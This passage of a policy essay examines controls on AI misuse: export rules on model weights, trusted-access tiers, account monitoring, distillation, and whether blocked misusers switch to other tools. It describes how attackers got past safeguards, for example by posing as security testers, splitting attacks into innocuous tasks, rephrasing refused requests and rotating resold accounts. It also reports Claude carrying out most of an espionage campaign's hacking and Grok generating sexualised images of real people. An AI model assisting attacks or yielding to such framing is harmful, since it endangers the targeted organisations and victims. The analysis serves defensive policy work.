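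Because of the exemption, a company that might have needed permission to copy its weights to a data centre in a country outside the favoured group could have posted the same weights online for everyone, including that country's government. The 1990s rules, by contrast, treated posting encryption code online as an export. The exemption makes sense if the aim was to stop rival states from getting secret weights. The controls would have done very little against misuse, because a criminal can use an open-weight model but would hardly ever be the buyer in a licensed transfer of closed weights.

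Like a key-length limit, a limit on training operations is easy to check but goes out of date. Faster computers made permitted 40-bit products weaker every year, whereas better training methods make the models below a fixed computing limit more capable every year. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Gomes points out that the changes most likely to make a model dangerous, such as removing its refusals, take negligible computing, so rules of this kind don't cover them.

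The American rule never took full effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with countries in the less favoured groups, not to the treatment of weights in particular.

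### Whether weights are speech

A rule that did cover published weights would face a constitutional challenge. The courts in *Bernstein* and *Junger* treated encryption source code as speech. In 2024, a group of civil-society organisations and academics, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, warned the government that courts might apply the same reasoning to export controls on publishing weights, and argued that such controls could unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue.

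Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, thinks the encryption cases don't establish such a right. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion relied on that, but it expressly left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Rozenshtein considers weights closer to object code because they are billions of numbers that even an expert can't read, and their main use is to make a machine do something.

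On this view, weights don't count as speech just because they convey information about themselves. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. If it did, the First Amendment would cover nearly everything people make or do.

Comparing weights to scientific data is a better argument for protecting them as speech than the slogan that code is speech. Scientists publish data that nobody can read unaided, such as the raw output of a DNA sequencer, and weights are partly a compressed record of their training data. Researchers also analyse weights with software to learn how models work. Rozenshtein accepts the comparison with data but replies that people mostly run weights rather than study them. Most people likewise wanted encryption source code because it encrypted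 things, yet the *Bernstein* majority protected it because some people used it to communicate. A court that focused on how researchers use weights, rather than how most people do, might well protect them too.

Rozenshtein concedes that people may have a right to use AI models, much as the government could not ban a video game merely because its program is unreadable. A ban on weights could infringe that right if it left people with no other way to use a model, but this would rarely happen because most people use models hosted by a provider. Rozenshtein also concedes that the First Amendment would apply if someone published weights as a protest against regulation. The government could still win if the restriction served an important interest unrelated to suppressing a message and went no further than necessary.

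That last test probably matters more than whether weights count as speech. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was protected speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did. A narrow rule on weights, with clear criteria and a right of appeal, could survive a court challenge in the same way. A licensing system as open-ended as the one Bernstein faced would be much easier to challenge. None of this stops a company from choosing to keep its weights private or affects publishers in China.

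### What withholding can achieve

Keeping weights private limits misuse of a model's added capability only until an equally good open model appears. Suppose people make 100 attempts a month to misuse a new model with private weights, the provider blocks 90% of them, and everyone it blocks switches to the best open-weight model. The open model is 40% as useful at first and improves steadily until it is just as good after six months, so it averages 70%. If one successful attempt with the new model causes one unit of harm, the provider's controls prevent 600 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.7) = 162 units over the six months and none after that. If open models catch up in three months instead, the total is 81.

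Each new model brings a new delay, so a developer that always keeps its best model closed continues to get some benefit for as long as open models lag behind. The size of that benefit depends on what defenders can do during the delay. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations to which Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. The count comes from Anthropic and supports its own release decision, and the vulnerabilities still have to be fixed, but software makers can release fixes within weeks. A six-month delay is probably less useful in biology, because new vaccines and better disease surveillance usually take longer than that.

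Gomes argues that restricting access can make matters worse by pushing people towards unmonitored products. Most of the evidence is about other things, such as chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. The survey is weak evidence about people who want to do harm. The argument is stronger for honest users in countries with few chips of their own, who would lose a model they could control and might turn to whichever foreign supplier remained.

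The best argument for withholding model weights is that so few organisations can publish a leading model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90% of the world's frontier computing power, and the cost of a leading model multiplies by two to three and a half each year. An agreement on the most dangerous AI models would need perhaps a dozen companies, most of them in those two countries, whereas no agreement among governments or companies in the 1990s could have covered everyone able to write an encryption program. Companies might also stop publishing weights on their own, since giving away a model gets harder to justify as the cost of making one rises.

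But one publisher is enough to supply everybody. The strongest open-weight models come from China, which has received only about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese companies have still stayed within months of the leaders. American officials say this is partly due to distillation, which works even when the stronger model's weights are secret. Few people could run a model the size of Kimi K3 at home, but anyone can rent the computers, and smaller models catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the leading ones within a year.

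The decision therefore depends on how a developer's model compares with the best open one. Releasing a model that is well ahead of every open one gives attackers something new that the developer can never take back, while releasing one that is behind the best open model gives them almost nothing. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban that stopped only American publishers would have blocked models like Ergo, which is about three months behind a Chinese model that anyone can already download.

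## Controls on who may use a served model

A company that keeps its model's weights private still has to decide who may use the model over the internet. A refusal depends mostly on the text of a conversation, but the provider may also know where an account connects from, who pays for it and what its user asked for last week. Deployment-level controls use this account information to restrict who may use the model and how.

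### Country limits and identity checks

Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and it bans accounts that evade this restriction. These bans sometimes stop work that a classifier lets through. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher who used Claude to build a catalogue of venom toxins. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered toxins that paralyse, and the work was part of a state-supported programme. Anthropic had designed its biology classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, so the classifier rarely intervened. The company banned the account in May 2026 for evading the country restriction.

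A user's location is only a rough indicator of intent. A country limit blocks harmless uses, such as help with chemistry homework, and people can get around it by routing their traffic through another country or buying access from a reseller.

Identity checks are harder to fake. Anthropic can require one when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. But a check establishes who opened an account, and someone else may be using it. For example, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's API key, the password that a customer's software uses to reach the model, and used it against other organisations for about three weeks. Most providers also have little reason to record nationality. When a US order in June 2026 required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals from two models, the company had no reliable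 way to identify them in real time.

### Trusted access

Some providers give vetted users more access than the public gets. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing and did not plan to release it generally. It did want to release models of this class widely once it had new safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported. In June it added 150 organisations in 15 countries, in industries such as power and healthcare, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). That month it also released Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers.

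Anthropic and OpenAI now also take applications from security workers more generally. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, and OpenAI has two under the name Daybreak:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw |
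| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Much the same work as Defense Access, with fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised tests, with fewer refusals on the newest models and access to specialised ones |

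In an example published by OpenAI, GPT-5.5 declined by default to demonstrate an attack on a known flaw in web software and offered defensive help, such as a scanner, instead. It built the demonstration for a verified user. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep some limits in place. Anthropic, for instance, prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data in all three of its tiers.

The higher tiers require a lot of proof. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can show an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. Without either, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference. It also has to run background checks on staff and control the devices they use. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but demand has slowed reviews.

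A skilled person who works alone testing shops' websites cannot meet these conditions, because both companies reserve their offensive tiers for organisations. An individual researcher in OpenAI's lower tier also gets the same safeguards as the general public on GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest general model. Anthropic is less restrictive, because even Defense Access includes its Mythos models.

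The companies have a reason to be strict, since every account with reduced safeguards is worth stealing. Anthropic requires API keys to be replaced at least weekly, which would have shortened the ShinyHunters attacker's three weeks of access. Small organisations may benefit without applying for access themselves. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* describes hospitals and utilities using Mythos 5 through other companies' security tools, though this doesn't help testers who need the model itself. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source security.

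### Who decides whom to trust

Trusted access resembles the 1997 encryption exception for banks, which relied partly on records that banks already had to keep. Anthropic creates a similar record by requiring most members of its programme to let it retain their data. But a dishonest bank could have used 128-bit encryption to hide its own messages, whereas a dishonest testing firm could use an unrestricted model to break into somebody else's network.

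The Commerce Department approved the banking exception, but AI companies now make most decisions about who may use their models. The US government helps review applications for Anthropic's top tier and has worked with the company on expanding Glasswing. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that AI companies are becoming de facto gatekeepers for strategically important technology. They may know more about it than governments do, but their commercial incentives don't necessarily match the public interest.

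Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An applicant it turns down can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic decides that application too. The State Department had similarly broad discretion over encryption on the munitions list, but Congress could at least threaten to change the rules, as it did in 1999. Anthropic also declined to name the organisations it added to Glasswing in June, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether it chose the defenders who most needed help or the customers it most wanted.

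### Misuse that no single request reveals

Once an account is open, the provider can monitor its activity over time, which matters because someone can build a harmful project almost entirely out of harmless-looking requests. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese studio was using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps. The studio had told users that everyone on the service was human, and over two weeks the invented people exchanged messages with at least 25,000 of them. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so the deception and the way the studio made money from it became clear only from the operation as a whole.

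The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. The company's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write software and run commands, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

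The operators got around Claude's refusals by lying about their purpose and hiding the overall plan:

1. They claimed to work for security companies and to be testing their clients' defences.
2. Their software split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each job looked legitimate by itself.
3. The software collected Claude's results and sent it the next job, often for several targets at once.
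4. A person stepped in to approve the important decisions, such as when to start an attack and which data to take.

In one attack, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the human operator took two to ten minutes to review its work. Anthropic estimated from the speed and pattern of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, several per second, faster than any human team could have typed them.

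Anthropic eventually detected the group through its sustained activity rather than any single request. Over the next ten days, it traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. However, it confirmed that the group had already broken into a handful of targets. Claude had extracted data from some of them and sorted it by intelligence value. Evidence also suggested that the group had passed its access on to other teams, and closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network.

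The bans probably protected some of the remaining targets, but it is hard to say how many. Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers. Its results included passwords that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries, so people had to check them. Anthropic's report gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot work out how long detection took.

Woodward and Rogoyski note that independent analysts found the espionage group's tools unsophisticated and largely open source, and thought the new elements were how the group coordinated them and the volume of work. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, where they scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The group received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 known attack techniques, fewer than several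 low-risk users had tried. A system that only counted suspicious techniques would have missed what made the group dangerous.

### Thirty days of customers' data

A provider has to store requests to compare them across days and accounts. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 also covers Mythos 5 and later models of both kinds, and Anthropic can keep data longer for a safety investigation or a legal requirement. Customers with zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic would not store their data, had to accept the rule or stay on older models.

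Many businesses objected, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that some customers have strict rules about who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. Letting another company store their data can also require them to notify their own customers and change contracts. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* raised the concern that data kept for safety monitoring might also become visible to the government.

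OpenAI and Anthropic both responded with ways to monitor patterns without letting their staff read the data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which the customer either stores the data or holds the encryption keys to it. Automated checks look for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Anthropic's version also lets customers store the data themselves, but sends the warnings to the customer's staff for review.

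Anthropic's arrangement suits a bank worried about a stolen password or a rogue employee. It looks weaker if the customer itself is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the customer. OpenAI can act on its signal directly, but its staff would have to judge the case without seeing the conversations unless the customer chose to share them.

Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, it let eligible customers use Fable models for internal work with zero data retention. Classifiers still checked their requests, but Anthropic lost some of its ability to find patterns among those customers. This was fairly safe if they were all well-known banks and manufacturers, though such companies also have passwords stolen.

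### What ban figures can show

Anthropic (2025) began publishing ban figures with the second half of 2024:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |

Anthropic overturned about 3% to 4% of appealed bans, but this is a poor guide to how often it bans honest users, because only 3% to 5% of bans were appealed. If 1% of the bans in the second half of 2025 were mistakes, that would be 14,500 accounts, of which Anthropic restored at most 1,700.

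Anthropic's ban totals also don't measure the number of misusers, because they include accounts banned for breaking its commercial terms or country limits, and one organisation can hold thousands of accounts. The formula for harm prevented uses the number of attempts at misuse and the share blocked. A ban total gives neither, because it leaves out everyone the company failed to notice.

Trends are just as hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of their selected accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the study year and 56% in the second. They took this as a sign that AI was helping people carry out more dangerous attacks, but acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and those accounts may not be typical.

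Counts of reports to the authorities are also hard to interpret. Anthropic (2025) reported 613 items to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. This eightfold rise could reflect more abuse, more users or better detection. US law requires AI providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI keeps flagged images for this purpose even when a customer has zero data retention. For other kinds of misuse, Anthropic says it shares information with authorities where appropriate, which leaves much to its own judgement.

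Detailed case reports are more useful than totals because they show how people got past the controls, but they cover only the cases that the company found and chose to publish. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. This is encouraging, though a careful attacker might have escaped notice.

### Distillation

A company can copy some of a served model's abilities without obtaining its weights. It sends the model many requests and trains another model on the answers. This method, called distillation, is the main way to copy a served model's abilities short of theft. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using distillation to build competitors.

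In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It gave traffic figures for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
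| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign shows why banning individual accounts achieves little. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation and act against them together. It also shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training.

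Stronger safeguards on one model can also shift copying to other models. Anthropic reported that Z.AI tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities before releasing GLM-5.3, then gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. Z.AI's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker protection.

Monitoring can show a provider sensitive data from people who never chose to use its model. Anthropic's investigation found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. Those requests included internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies, whose employees had not chosen to use Claude and so had no chance to object to Anthropic's monitoring.

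On 8 September, three US security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, alleging "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is one, but that does not rebut the allegations about fake accounts and stolen payment cards.

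People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic's research found that distillation can bring large improvements from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, so a substantial effect is plausible. But Anthropic competes with them, and its traffic figures don't show how good their models would have been without the copied answers.

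The answer affects how much a company gains by keeping its weights private. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained on its answers. In the earlier example of a model with private weights, the provider's controls prevented 27 units of harm for each month that open models took to catch up. Stopping distillation would prevent another 54 units if it added two months to that delay, but almost none if Chinese developers could have made equally good training data themselves.

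## Where blocked AI misuse goes

When Anthropic banned Alibaba's accounts, it saw the traffic return through a second pool of accounts. Providers seldom learn that much about the people they block, so most of the evidence on cyberattacks shows which models attackers use but not why. The evidence on image generation is somewhat better, because people openly share those tools and complain when a new version is more restrictive.

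### Cheap models and resold access

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. A hacking framework is software that breaks an attack into jobs and passes them to an AI model. The 2025 espionage group had to build its own framework, but anyone can now download one.

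The framework the NCSC sees most is ARTEX, which a developer released in July 2026 for authorised security testing. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so each user connects one. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), ARTEX works with Claude and GPT, but the copies that attackers run mostly use Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, relatively low cost and lack of visible guardrails when the user describes the work as a security test.

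Only the last of those reasons involves safeguards. Someone who picks DeepSeek to save money was not displaced by them, and might have picked it even if Claude refused nothing. So the FBI's finding shows where attackers end up, but it doesn't measure d, the share of blocked people who switch.

The ARTEX case is better evidence about r, which measures how well the substitute serves attackers. The FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and that people with minimal technical expertise can use it to run complex attacks. One campaign took personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Yet the NCSC found that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. For badly defended targets, a cheap model is probably good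 enough, which puts r close to 1. In that case, even perfect safeguards on the leading models would have prevented few of these attacks. Kimi K3's failure to complete any of the browser attacks suggests that the same substitute may be much worse against a well-defended target.

Resold access works differently, because the buyer gets the same model by another route. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that spread traffic over networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account when it is banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), adds that some customers' software switches automatically to another route when a provider blocks the first. Both documents are about companies copying models,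 but the NCSC's warning indicates that hackers buy from resellers too.

In the formula, resale lowers b, the share of attempts that the control blocks, but doesn't change d. It defeats bans and country limits more thoroughly than it defeats classifiers, which can still check each request when it reaches the provider. The banned user may not even have to pay extra. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a market that sells access to American models at a steep discount, using stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk.

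### What refused users did next

Threat reports from AI companies occasionally describe what users did after a refusal, and Google's have the most useful examples. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, describes someone who pasted a publicly available jailbreak into Gemini and asked for a tool to flood websites with traffic. Gemini refused, and the person abandoned the session. Later that year, Google described a China-linked hacker who was refused help with a compromised system, then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition and got useful answers.

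The first of these people may have given up or gone elsewhere. The second rephrased the request, which is the easiest response to a refusal and doesn't count as displacement.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case closer to real displacement. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. The user later came back for help editing a progress report, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help in planning it. OpenAI could see this only because the user returned. The refusal may still have made the campaign slower or worse, but nobody measured whether it did.

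Many attackers don't need to switch to another model. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, reports that four groups used mostly Claude, with some DeepSeek, in attacks between May and August 2026. They often got past the safeguards by presenting the work as authorised testing. One group compromised at least 15 organisations while targeting Argentine healthcare, and even the two less skilled groups broke into several targets. This is evidence that b was low for these groups on the models they used. However, the sample is skewed, because the security company CrowdStrike found the groups through servers that all four had left open to the internet.

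Some misuse may move between models from the same company. All the malicious cyber activity that Anthropic found between December 2025 and August 2026 was on its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos are one explanation, but those models also cost more and were available for less of that period. Anthropic could find out more from its own records, by checking whether people blocked on Fable then finished the job on Opus. (Its apps pass many blocked requests to an Opus model automatically, which makes this an unusually easy switch to study.)

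Fake substitutes also make it harder to tell where blocked misuse goes. Criminals sold the service Xanthorox as a private, custom-built AI for hacking, but Google reported in early 2026 that it ran on several commercial and third-party AI products, including Gemini. Researchers who interviewed hackers about which tool they had switched to would have counted Xanthorox as a substitute, even though some of the hackers' requests were going back to a company with safeguards.

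### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI's November 2022 release of Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image generator, was close to a natural experiment. The company had filtered sexual images out of the training data, but anyone could still download earlier versions trained on data that included adult material.

Many users complained, and about two weeks later Stability released version 2.1 with a looser filter. A group called Unstable Diffusion tried to raise money on Kickstarter to train a model without the restriction. Kickstarter suspended the campaign, so the group asked for donations directly. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Stanford Internet Observatory researcher Thiel (2023) wrote that version 1.5 was still the most popular model for generating explicit imagery more than a year after its release.

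For people who wanted sexual images, d was evidently high, and r was close to 1 because the old version served their purpose at least as well as an unfiltered new version would have. Unlike the older cars without steering locks, the old version won't wear out.

The experiment doesn't isolate a single cause, because version 2.0 also had a new component for interpreting prompts. That component made the model worse at imitating named artists, and some people stayed with version 1.5 for that reason. Nobody knows how many casual users took whatever version their app offered and never looked for another.

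In *How AI is being used to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse images, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be illegal and judged that nearly 3,000 broke UK law. The IWF warned that offenders can legally download everything they need and then generate images offline, where no provider can detect them.

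That is strong evidence about the tools available to committed offenders, but it can't be used to estimate d, because the IWF didn't know whether any of them had first tried a served model and been refused. A forum where people trade technical advice would also attract those most willing to install software.

### When tools come down

Websites that host models can remove them, and payment companies can press the websites to do it. Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted it from the model-hosting site Hugging Face in August 2024. Other people's copies stayed online, and the deletion seems to have made very little difference.

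Civitai was a harder test because its users relied on it for more than storage. The site hosted add-ons that adapt an image model to a particular style or person, and it let people generate images without installing anything. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable add-ons for imitating identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. These add-ons had been downloaded nearly 15 million times, and 96% of them depicted women. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people, but its card processor still cut it off.

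Users had saved many of the banned models. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, where an organised group was re-uploading them. If nearly all of the 35,000 had been on Civitai, roughly one in seven had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. This is only a rough guide because the two counts used different methods.

It's also a measure of supply. People who had already downloaded a model lost nothing, while newcomers had to find a copy and run it themselves or pay someone else to run it. There is no count of the abusive images made before and after the ban, which would show whether the extra trouble made a difference to their number.

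The developer of ARTEX, a hacking tool, withdrew its code on 8 October 2026 after reports of abuse. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that internet scans from June to late November found 8,427 web consoles run by ARTEX users, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal.

| | Before 8 October | After 8 October |
|---|---|---|
| Consoles first seen | 831 | 7,596 |
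| New consoles per week | Fewer than 10 in August; roughly 150 on average from September | 900 to 1,300 |

An English translation appeared on the day the original went down, and by 24 November people had made more than 6,900 copies of it on the same code-sharing site. For *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'*, Cox (2026) interviewed several people who were distributing ARTEX.

The withdrawal did not stop ARTEX from spreading. But it may not have caused the increase, because use was already growing quickly in September and the attacks had brought ARTEX a lot of publicity. There is no control group to show what would have happened without the withdrawal. The scans also count internet addresses rather than people, so a console that changes address is counted twice, and many consoles belong to researchers and professional testers. Half of the consoles were reachable for eight days or less.

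### People who don't switch

If blocked users always found a substitute, removing a safeguard from a popular product would barely change total misuse. Something close to such a removal happened in the last days of 2025, when users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, and its definition of sexualised images included pictures of people in swimwear.

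Free software that could do this had existed for about three years. Some of Grok's users had presumably tried it, but most of those three million images probably wouldn't have existed without Grok. Many people will apparently misuse a tool that is in front of them but won't install one. For them d is low, and an ordinary refusal prevents most of the harm. X restricted the feature in January 2026, but no published study has tracked how many users then turned to "nudify" apps, which specialise in such images. That number would have been the most direct estimate of d available.

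Lack of skill can stop people too. In a 2026 trial by the research group Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5% of those with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those who had only the internet. The difference could easily be chance, and the group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Taken at face value, the trial suggests that novices denied AI would do about as well with the internet alone, because neither gave most of them enough help to succeed. But the models dated from mid-2025, so the result is a poor guide to what novices could do with current ones.

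No comparable public trial has given one group of novices a leading model without safeguards and another group the best open-weight model. The reports of unskilled attackers using ARTEX can't substitute for such a trial, because investigators hear mostly about attacks that worked.

People who switch can still be caught. US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man in 2024 with using Stable Diffusion to make abuse images at home, where no AI company could see the requests. The police investigation began with a report from Instagram, which had detected images he was accused of sending to a boy. CrowdStrike's four groups also exposed themselves through their own servers. The formula counts a successful switch as harm done, so it leaves out cases where police catch the offender early enough to protect later victims.

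### Why blocked requests are a bad measure

A provider's count of blocked requests is the same whether people give up or find a substitute, and it includes every repeated attempt by the same person. Suppose ten people try to misuse a model, each would do one unit of harm if they succeeded, and each gets 20 refusals, for a total of 200 blocked requests. Two rephrase until they succeed, three switch to an open model that is half as useful, and five give up. The control stopped eight people from misusing the original model, but three of them did half the harm elsewhere, so it prevented 6.5 of the 10 units of harm.

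Real request counts are even harder to interpret. Lenhard's company, which sells fraud detection, put 14 decoy AI servers online and recorded 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. Only about 6% of the addresses, fewer than 700, ever sent a request for a model to generate something. Most requests only checked which models or software versions the servers had. At least one visitor sent a long message declaring that all safety features were disabled, which suggests that some people do look for an unrestricted model, but the total of 426,832 requests would greatly exaggerate how many.

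The number of blocked requests can also understate the benefit of safeguards. A person who expects a refusal may never ask, and logs don't record those prevented attempts.

### A study that could measure the difference

A provider could do much better with the help of an independent research body and at least two competitors. The study would need to block dangerous requests for everyone, since nobody should leave a control group free to attack hospitals. It could vary what happens after the block:

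1. When a classifier blocks a request, the provider randomly assigns the account to a plain refusal, a switch to a weaker model, or a refusal with an invitation to apply for vetted access. Investigators who don't know the assignment then decide which accounts were really attempting misuse.
2. The research body looks for the same people elsewhere. Providers send it coded versions of payment details, internet addresses and malware samples, so that it can match accounts without reading customers' conversations. Logs from servers that attackers leave exposed, like those CrowdStrike found, show whether a refused job went to another model and how soon.
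3. Separately, volunteers with different levels of skill attack a simulated, properly defended network. Some get a leading model without safeguards, some the best open-weight model and some only a search engine. Their success rates and times give r.
4. The provider introduces its next safeguard on different products at randomly chosen dates. If attempts fall where the safeguard is new, some people were probably deterred from trying.

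The first step would also test Gomes's prediction that restrictions will push less activity out of sight when people have a monitored alternative.

The researchers would lose track of many people, but they could still put limits on the answer, which a count of bans alone can't do. Suppose investigators confirm 200 blocked misusers, and the research body establishes what 100 of them did next and finds that 30 switched. If none of the untraced people switched, d is 15%, and if all of them did, it is 65%. If the substitute is half as useful, the control prevented between 67.5% and 92.5% of the harm that the blocked people would have done.

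The estimate would go out of date whenever someone published a better open-weight model, so the volunteers' trial would need repeating several times a year. The trial is the easiest part to start, because it needs no customer data and government testers already have suitable simulated networks. The matching is harder, because competing companies would have to share information about customers who misuse their models, and privacy law may limit what they can exchange. Misusers who pay with stolen cards and connect through other people's computers would be the hardest to match, and they are probably the most likely to switch.

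## The June 2026 export order on two AI models and the dispute over the encryption precedent

In June 2026, US officials learned of a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. They responded with export law, the government's main tool against encryption in the 1990s, and barred every foreign national from using the model. Anthropic had to switch it off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The controls lasted 18 days, and people have since argued over whether they repeated the mistakes of the encryption controls.

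### From release to shutdown and back

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government review of leading models |
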